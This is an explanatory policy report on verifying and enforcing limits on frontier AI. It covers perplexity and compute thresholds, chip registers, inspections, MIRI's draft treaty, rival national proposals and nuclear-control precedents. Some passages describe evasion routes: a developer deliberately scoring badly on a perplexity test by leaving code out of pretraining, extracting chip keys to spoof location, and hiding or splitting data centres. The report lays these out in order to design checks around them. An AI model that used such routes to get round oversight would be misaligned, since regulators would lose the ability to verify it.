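| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
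| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Models he expects | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The figures therefore record what happened at OpenAI but don't show at what score a model would become too dangerous to build.

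If efficiency triples, a developer reaches a perplexity limit sooner but is still bound by it. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since gains in efficiency account for much of the recent acceleration. A developer can also measure perplexity throughout pretraining, so an inspector could halt a run as it approached the limit.

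One of Pachocki's four caveats is that laboratories test on different texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI took its figures from its internal codebase, which rivals cannot normally see. But Microsoft tested a model on it with OpenAI's permission and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison worked partly because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models give a whole passage the same probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. The total of −ln p is the same for both, so the average per token is a sixth lower for the model with 120, which makes it look better although both predict equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides by the length of the text in bytes.

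A more serious caveat for a safety limit is that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

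Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. No model can predict text perfectly, and as models approach that score, smaller reductions in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence. A regulator that lowered the limit in equal steps could therefore permit increasingly large jumps in ability.

A limit would also give developers, who now want low perplexity, a reason to score badly. A company close to the limit could leave computer code out of pretraining, do poorly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. An inspector would need varied test texts that the developer had not seen, as well as access to the later training.

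None of these limits is enough alone, but they can apply at different times. A compute threshold can determine who needs permission before training, perplexity can show when to stop a run, and capability tests can inform decisions about using the model. The compute threshold matters most for catching a developer hiding its work, because inspectors can look for chips without the developer's help.

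### Finding the chips

The EU's threshold and Biden's both relied on developers to report their own compute. Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding an undeclared training run.

A chip register would record each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. This is feasible because so few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Ansari thinks a register needs some engineering but no new research.

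A register started today would miss many chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as those in the example above could reach even 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Owners are very unlikely to have hidden so many together, but a violator would need far fewer to breach the limit.

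A register also has to record where each chip is now. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it and cannot be in Beijing, some 4,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer from the permitted place.

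Congress may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers verify where their chips are through signals of this kind, site inspections or sworn statements. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had yet to pass.

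Nvidia has also said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Both measures are meant to catch smuggling to China. They would show where a chip is but not what it is computing, and the bill gives nobody the power to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

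Governments can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres in another country without its consent. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it would need large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 could use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips with their cooling fit in a 12-metre container. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but none of the smaller ones.

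The 10,000 chips in the example are therefore about the fewest that satellites can reliably find at one site. A violator could use 1,000 chips and reach 10^25 in 289 days, or train faster by dividing 10,000 chips among ten sites connected by a network. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained small models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though training a frontier model this way would be much harder. Satellites are even less reliable when a site is deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 chips. However, they relied on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

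Electricity records can help identify data centres where the utility cooperates. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's use stays high and steady. But the world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so looking for smaller sites means checking many more of them. Refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a climate simulation can look much like a training run. Governments can use power monitoring now to choose which sites to inspect, but Ansari found no published study of how often it would produce false alarms.

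### Finding out what the chips do

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, check them against a register and install cameras to show if anyone removes chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Inspectors could also confirm that a site had been switched off. But they could not tell by looking at a working data centre whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and they would miss anything at a site they did not know about.

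Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A regulator could immediately use these records to find large training runs. The records would not show a run on a developer's own computers, and a customer could divide a run among several providers so that none of them saw the total.

Software can also classify what the chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. In one set of experiments that Ansari describes, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. The users in those experiments were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users who are.

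A more rigorous method accounts for all of a data centre's computing. The owner declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the declarations, then calculate whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden run. Even small gaps in the accounting can matter. If a site with 10,000 of the example's chips runs all year and accounts for 95% of its work, the other 5% comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a limit of 10^25 but six times a limit of 10^24. The inspectors also need computers that both sides trust for the reruns, and no such facility exists.

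Chips could instead report their own use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could probably falsify them. More secure designs would put a separate processor in a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years for enough of it to reach data centres.

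That makes five and a half to eight years in all. If training keeps getting more efficient, at a threefold gain each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take only about 24 after five and a half years. The trend may not last that long, and a ban on frontier training would probably slow it, especially if the ban also restricted research. But if a government waits for perfect chips before agreeing to a limit, the limit might by then be too low to police.

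Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices to existing chips in the meantime. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure their power use, so inspectors could compare both with the owner's declarations. Governments could fit these devices without replacing the chips, but engineers still have to solve several technical problems, and each side would need to be sure the devices were not stealing its models.

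Inspectors would also have to watch how developers use finished models, because more thinking time can make a model more capable. Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring or restricting models in use and found commercial technology for fifteen of them. He rated none adequate against a well-resourced state that wanted to cheat.

### Asking the people involved

An embedded evaluator can notice things that no chip or satellite would reveal, such as a new algorithm that makes training far cheaper, or staff using an untested model to design its successor. METR's access to Anthropic shows that the method is ready for use at a willing company. But METR's staff cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so they could miss such an algorithm, and they would not know about a secret project elsewhere. An international agreement might also require Chinese evaluators inside American companies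 and American evaluators inside Chinese companies, which neither government has offered to accept.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that inspectors do not know exists. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the simplest methods to set up, since neither needs new technology. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87% with 200 people (1 − 0.99^200) and about 18% with 20. A government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families, so the real chances might be much lower.

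Interviewers can check different employees' accounts for contradictions, but practised liars may go undetected. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or intercept messages without the other side's permission. Their findings are hard to share because publishing the evidence may expose the source, and other governments may not believe a claim they cannot check.

These are the most promising methods available now for finding a hidden project, and they would work best against a large one. They will become less effective as AI does more of the research, because a developer that needs only 20 people to build a frontier model has far fewer who might talk.

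## What would a treaty against superintelligence require?

Chip registers and inspectors are of little use until governments agree on what to enforce. The most detailed text governments could start from is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It grew out of a sketch accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress, among others, had asked what legislation would help. The paper Scher and colleagues presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in 2026 is a shorter version of the same proposal, so it adds no independent support.

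They did not expect anyone to sign soon. They wrote the draft for a time when American and Chinese leaders already fear superintelligence, and they accept that signing it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead and imposing costs on industry.

### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would join first because they lead the world in AI by a substantial margin, as MIRI's *Summary* notes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

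The two founders would therefore try to bring in everyone else, mainly by controlling chips. Members could buy AI chips from one another under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse orders from outsiders. Reluctant governments might also face sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft envisages a similar arrangement for chips.

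An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and reviewing training runs. In an emergency its director-general could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. France or India would therefore have to obey rules that the United States and China could rewrite without their consent. The 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also accept unequal terms, but two of them cannot change those terms for everyone else.

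### What members could not do

The draft defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unauthorised development that broke the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a system met the definition. This avoids the problem with the Sanders and Casar bill, where a court would have to interpret the definitions.

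| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval before the run, and monitoring during it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |

A French university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would first have to give the technical body access to its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then have to visit the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The university could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

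Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft treaty would let companies keep running these models, so the public would keep its chatbots. This was a reasonable concession in August 2025, when they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. METR has since found that AI has sped up Anthropic's work, which makes the concession much riskier now. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to restrict its use as well as its training. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need such restrictions for the newest models, which would make it more intrusive and less popular than their draft.

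The rules on chips would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters at declared, monitored sites. They could still own the chips and use them for permitted work, much as cloud customers use computers in somebody else's building. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

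The figure of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. At high efficiency, that many chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore train small models freely but could not practically break the ban.

That calculation holds only if algorithms stop improving. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, in three years 16 chips could do in 27 days what takes them two years today. Individual discoveries can also come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

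This is why the draft also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose models, ways to train them across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would class each restricted subject as controlled, so that research could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Members could not let anyone fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

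### Following up a suspected violation

Suppose American analysts suspect that a member outside the council is training a model on 2,000 undeclared H100s. If the United States followed every step, the case would go like this:

1. It tells the suspected country, the director-general and the council. The country has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the United States asks for a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site at short notice. Once the council agrees, the country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.
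3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a member takes "Protective Actions", which can mean sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing the chips or bombing the data centre.

The inspectors would arrive on about the sixth day even if the council agreed immediately. By then 2,000 chips could have reached the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is deliberately low. The same chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the procedure is fast enough to catch a small hidden site before it completes a run on today's frontier scale. It would be much too slow against a site with 100,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. In an emergency, the draft lets a member act without taking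 the earlier steps.

The procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the council, so as the text stands either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. They could copy that rule only with a larger council, since with two members a single vote would have to be enough either to start an inspection or to stop it.

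If China suspected the United States and could not get an inspection, it would have to rely on its own intelligence and threats. The draft allows for this by letting any member take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval. The council reviews these actions afterwards, but either country could veto a finding against itself there too.

A country that never joined would have no duty to explain itself or admit inspectors. Members could refuse it chips and impose sanctions, much as they would with a violator. Using force against it would be harder to justify legally. Members would promise each other not to retaliate against proper Protective Actions, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not signed it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state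 may also act against an imminent attack, but force against a training run that might produce something dangerous in a year's time is much harder to defend on that basis.

### How long it would last

The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades, and that a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

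These conditions are in the discussion, not in the treaty's articles. Legally, the restrictions would end when the council amended the treaty, so either the United States or China could keep them in force indefinitely by refusing to agree to an amendment. A government that was behind when the treaty took effect might have a reason to refuse even after the science was settled.

A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. That requirement might be enforceable against a small country, but it is hard to see who could make the United States comply. Scher and colleagues mention a possible remedy, left out of their draft, that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's clusters remotely. This would strongly discourage leaving, but each would have to trust its rival not to use the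 switch in a dispute over something else.

### What could start before a full treaty

Governments have usually built up arms control gradually, and Scher and colleagues outline six stages, which they present as one possible path.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The two leaders renounce some uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments start tracking chips and developing methods of verification. |
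| 2. Communication | Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and give notice of major training runs. |
| 3. Commitments | The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. |
| 4. The agreement | The full treaty takes effect. |
| 5. Research | Members use the time to solve alignment and prepare for the social effects of superintelligence. |
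| 6. Superintelligence | Members build it with safeguards in place. |

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. The agreement that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions would fit the first, if Bessent described it correctly. Neither government has offered to give notice of training runs. The United States could not do so reliably without a law requiring its developers to report them, which Congress could pass without deciding whether it wanted a treaty.

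Several other preparations require no agreement about superintelligence. Governments could locate existing chips, pay for research into secure ones, train inspectors and try out verification with satellite images. The Chip Security Act would help with locating chips. Governments could also work with China to test whether openly published models help people make biological weapons. Such preparations could make a later treaty much quicker to put into effect.

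Under the full treaty, members would register the largest clusters first. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100s, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. The appendix with this timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the treaty's text gives members 120 days to consolidate all clusters. Negotiators would have to choose between these deadlines. The longer one seems more realistic, though it leaves more time to hide chips.

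A larger drawback of proceeding in stages is that developers would keep training until the fourth stage, so models might be much more capable by the time the ban took effect. Scher and colleagues themselves argue against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They defend the stages as steps governments can take while they are unwilling to do more.

### Miotti's and Browne's versions

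Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then make bilateral agreements with other countries. His June 2026 Persuasion article, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, compares this to the "trust but verify" approach to nuclear weapons. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the participating countries would respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. In September he added that this "does not mean a global regulator", only a coalition of strong countries.

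His version partly answers Dean Ball's fear of a global organisation with unchecked power. It is also meant to allow other AI development, including for defence, whereas MIRI's draft would stop nearly all progress in general-purpose models. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, his colleagues Leahy and Alfour also oppose a broad restriction on hardware, a ban on new American data centres, because it would not directly address the dangers.

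But permitted AI work would keep making algorithms and chips more efficient. Miotti himself warns that within a few years building a superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. MIRI's restrictions on research address this problem but are unpopular, and Miotti's articles offer no alternative. He also says the West's leverage over chips would verify the agreements. That leverage can help stop a country from buying more chips, but it does not reveal how the country uses the chips it already has.

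In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill along these lines on 8 September, which would also require the government to champion an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

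| | MIRI's draft | Miotti | Browne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States, then others by bilateral agreement | Britain, then a coalition |
| Legal authority over developers | National laws that the treaty requires | National bans | National bans |
| Defined limit | 10^24 FLOP, and restricted research | Superintelligence, with no figure | Superintelligence, with no figure |
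| Detection | Chip register, inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers | Satellites, intelligence and control of the chip supply | Not specified |
| Power to stop outsiders | Refusing chips, sanctions, sabotage and force | Export controls, sanctions and other deterrence | Not specified |
| Accountability | The council reviews its members' use of force | Not specified | Not specified |

Browne's proposal is the easiest of the three to start, since it needs only a vote in Parliament, but its direct effect would be small. Past treaties suggest how a coalition might develop from it. Dozens of countries have joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines was more successful, with production and use falling even though the United States, China and Russia stayed out. But a partial ban on landmines or child labour does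 good wherever it applies, and a partial ban on superintelligence might not.

Browne argues that every government should be able to agree on a ban, because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the peer Philip Hunt concedes that the major military powers have "a clear incentive" to use superintelligence for a decisive advantage, though they could lose control of their own forces by doing so. A government that expected to keep control would have little reason to join, so Browne's coalition would first have to persuade the US and Chinese governments that they could not control it.

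### Outsiders and secret projects

Miotti notes that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This shows that rivals can cooperate on something dangerous to both. The precedent is less reassuring about countries outside a treaty, since India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too.

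Chips give members more influence over outsiders than uranium did, because so few companies can make the best ones. But China has its own growing chip industry, so this influence depends on China being a member. Thousands of specialist researchers would also lose their work under the treaty, and a government outside it could hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western countries and Japan helped pay for an international centre that kept former weapons scientists in civilian work, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar.

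A member could also cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The West learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Although that convention had no inspectors and MIRI's draft has many, the case shows that a large number of people can keep a secret for years if their government wants them to.

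Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a hidden project with that of abandoning the treaty and racing. But a hidden project would have fewer chips than a legal one, could not recruit openly, and could not draw on published research if the research ban held. It would probably take longer to reach superintelligence than today's companies will, giving members more chances to find it.

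### The limits on research

Many scientists would object to the research ban even if they supported the rest of the treaty. The ban would be hard to apply because the same discovery can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. For example, a faster way to train a model that designs drugs might also work for a chatbot. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI.

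The ban on teaching and publishing certain kinds of computer science might also be unconstitutional in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The government used the act in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The ban would affect many more people than the act did, so a court would very likely have to decide whether it is constitutional.

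Another objection is that researchers may need better models to learn how to control them. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds. The models of 2026 are much more useful to study than those of 2023, and the draft would let researchers keep studying them. But if the remaining problems appear only in more capable systems, a long halt would delay the solution as well as the danger.

Dropping the research limits would make the treaty easier to accept, but the treaty would then have to keep lowering its compute limits and monitor smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues think widely owned consumer machines would eventually become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor these machines and think governments should not do so.

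### Could enforcement start a war?

Scher and colleagues cite several occasions on which states attacked weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. None of these attacks led to a world war, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so they are very weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China, or China bombed one in the United States.

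To limit the danger, the draft would require a state that used force to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and would forbid it from using the attack to change a government or take territory. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat makes cheating less likely, and so reduces the likely need for force. That is plausible between governments that both believe a superintelligence would kill them. But a government that came to doubt this would see a strike as an ordinary act of war, even if it had signed the treaty.

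A treaty between nuclear powers would be safer if its penalties went no further than sanctions, but it might be a weaker deterrent. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, governments could reasonably leave the use of force out of the text, because most arms control treaties leave it out.

### Is superintelligence too remote?

Axios reports that some critics see talk of doom as a form of hype for the AI industry and think society should attend to AI's effects on a human scale. The companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Alexandr Wang announced that "superintelligence is arriving" days after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that nobody had verified the proof.

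A treaty could be justified without certainty that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Suppose the treaty lasted 20 years and held up medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year. That delay would lead to 20 million deaths, equal to 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the treaty would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. For someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in those 20 years, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does, a treaty that removed all of the risk would exactly break even.

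The figure of a million lives is invented, and a fuller calculation would include lost wealth, the risk of war and future generations. But many experts put the risk well above the break-even point. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who is sure that this will not happen for 50 years could consistently reject a treaty now, but would still have a reason to support the chip register and the verification research, because both take years to develop and would be needed if the forecast proved wrong.

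## Which other international designs have been proposed?

MIRI's draft treaty would stop nearly all frontier development. Most other designs would let some of it continue, but they differ over who would own the technology and who could stop a developer. Several are modeled on institutions that already govern nuclear energy, aviation or satellites. Nuclear energy is the most useful precedent because governments debated putting a whole dangerous technology under international ownership in 1946, then settled for inspections in 1957.

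### How nuclear control turned out

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in January 1946, when the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on controlling atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, oversaw the drafting of an American proposal. He relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The panel included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb.

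The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspections alone would fail. If countries could legally enrich uranium, inspectors would have to judge what each one meant to do with it, and a government could switch from fuel to bombs with little warning. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intent. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

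President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

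Each order suited the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and the Soviet Union was in fact building one. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto because it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether Baruch's additions ruined a real chance of agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, so milder terms would probably have failed too.

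The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not turn civilian material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, though Trager, Harack and colleagues note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that such referrals are contentious and slow.

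The agency has been good at measuring the nuclear material it can inspect. In 1992 its tests showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors visited declared sites throughout the 1980s but missed a large secret enrichment programme, which was discovered only after the Gulf War. The agency then drew up wider inspection rights, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

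Even so, nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections probably explain part of this, along with alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Their essay, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), describes an international authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely developers released them. Developers would still own their models, and smaller projects would need no licence. The authority would deal only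 with existential risk, so each country could decide what an AI may say.

The essay gives no figure for the threshold and sets no penalty for a country that turns inspectors away. It says people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admits that a way of doing so has yet to be worked out. It suggests that companies first follow the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then adopt them.

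They also mentioned an early form of pacing, in which the new organisation would back an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities may grow each year. Altman and Brockman's essay of November 2026 includes no such organisation, so they came closer to naming an enforcer in the earlier proposal, when their models were far less capable.

OpenAI opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because this would take "something like a global surveillance regime". But an inspectorate would need much of the same surveillance, because if it looked only at declared projects, it could miss a secret one, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

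An AI inspectorate would also be harder to run than the IAEA. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. Nobody has a comparable measurement that separates a useful model from a dangerous one. Stealing uranium also leaves less of it behind, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything.

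The politics are also less favourable than they were for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers agreed that other countries should not get the bomb, and they largely exempted themselves from inspection. An agency for superintelligence would have to begin with the United States and China. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over atomic energy. The great powers share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them, so an agency that kept superintelligence from everyone else would be much easier to create than one that kept it from the great powers themselves.

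AI is in some ways easier to control than nuclear weapons, partly because chips are easier to restrict than uranium. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would also have a better reason to accept inspectors than Stalin had, since a bomb posed no such risk to the country that built it. But governments in 1946 had already seen the bomb destroy Hiroshima, and there has been no comparable demonstration of what a superintelligence could do.

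### Certifying countries

Trager and his eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, model their proposal on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines. It has no power to ground aircraft and leaves that to its members. The American aviation regulator can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country does not meet the standards. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same standards.

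The proposed International AI Organization would likewise certify governments instead of companies. If a Brazilian company wanted to train a large model, Brazil's own regulator would license the company, any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The two compute thresholds are roughly consistent, since 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The international organisation would check that Brazil had suitable laws and enforced them. If Brazil failed this check, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with Brazilian AI and could stop selling Brazil advanced chips.

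When a country breaks the rules, each government normally hopes that another will take on the burden of imposing sanctions, so often nobody does. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Every member would then already have the bans in its law, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change that law and risk losing its own certificate.

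Companies would keep their technology, and national regulators would decide what each company could do. The organisation's board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society. It might reserve seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA's board does. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Foreign inspectors would not need to enter an American laboratory, which should make the scheme more acceptable to the US government. Some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and an AI inspector might learn a training method worth billions. However, China would have to rely on an American regulator's account of what OpenAI was doing, backed only by an audit of the regulator.

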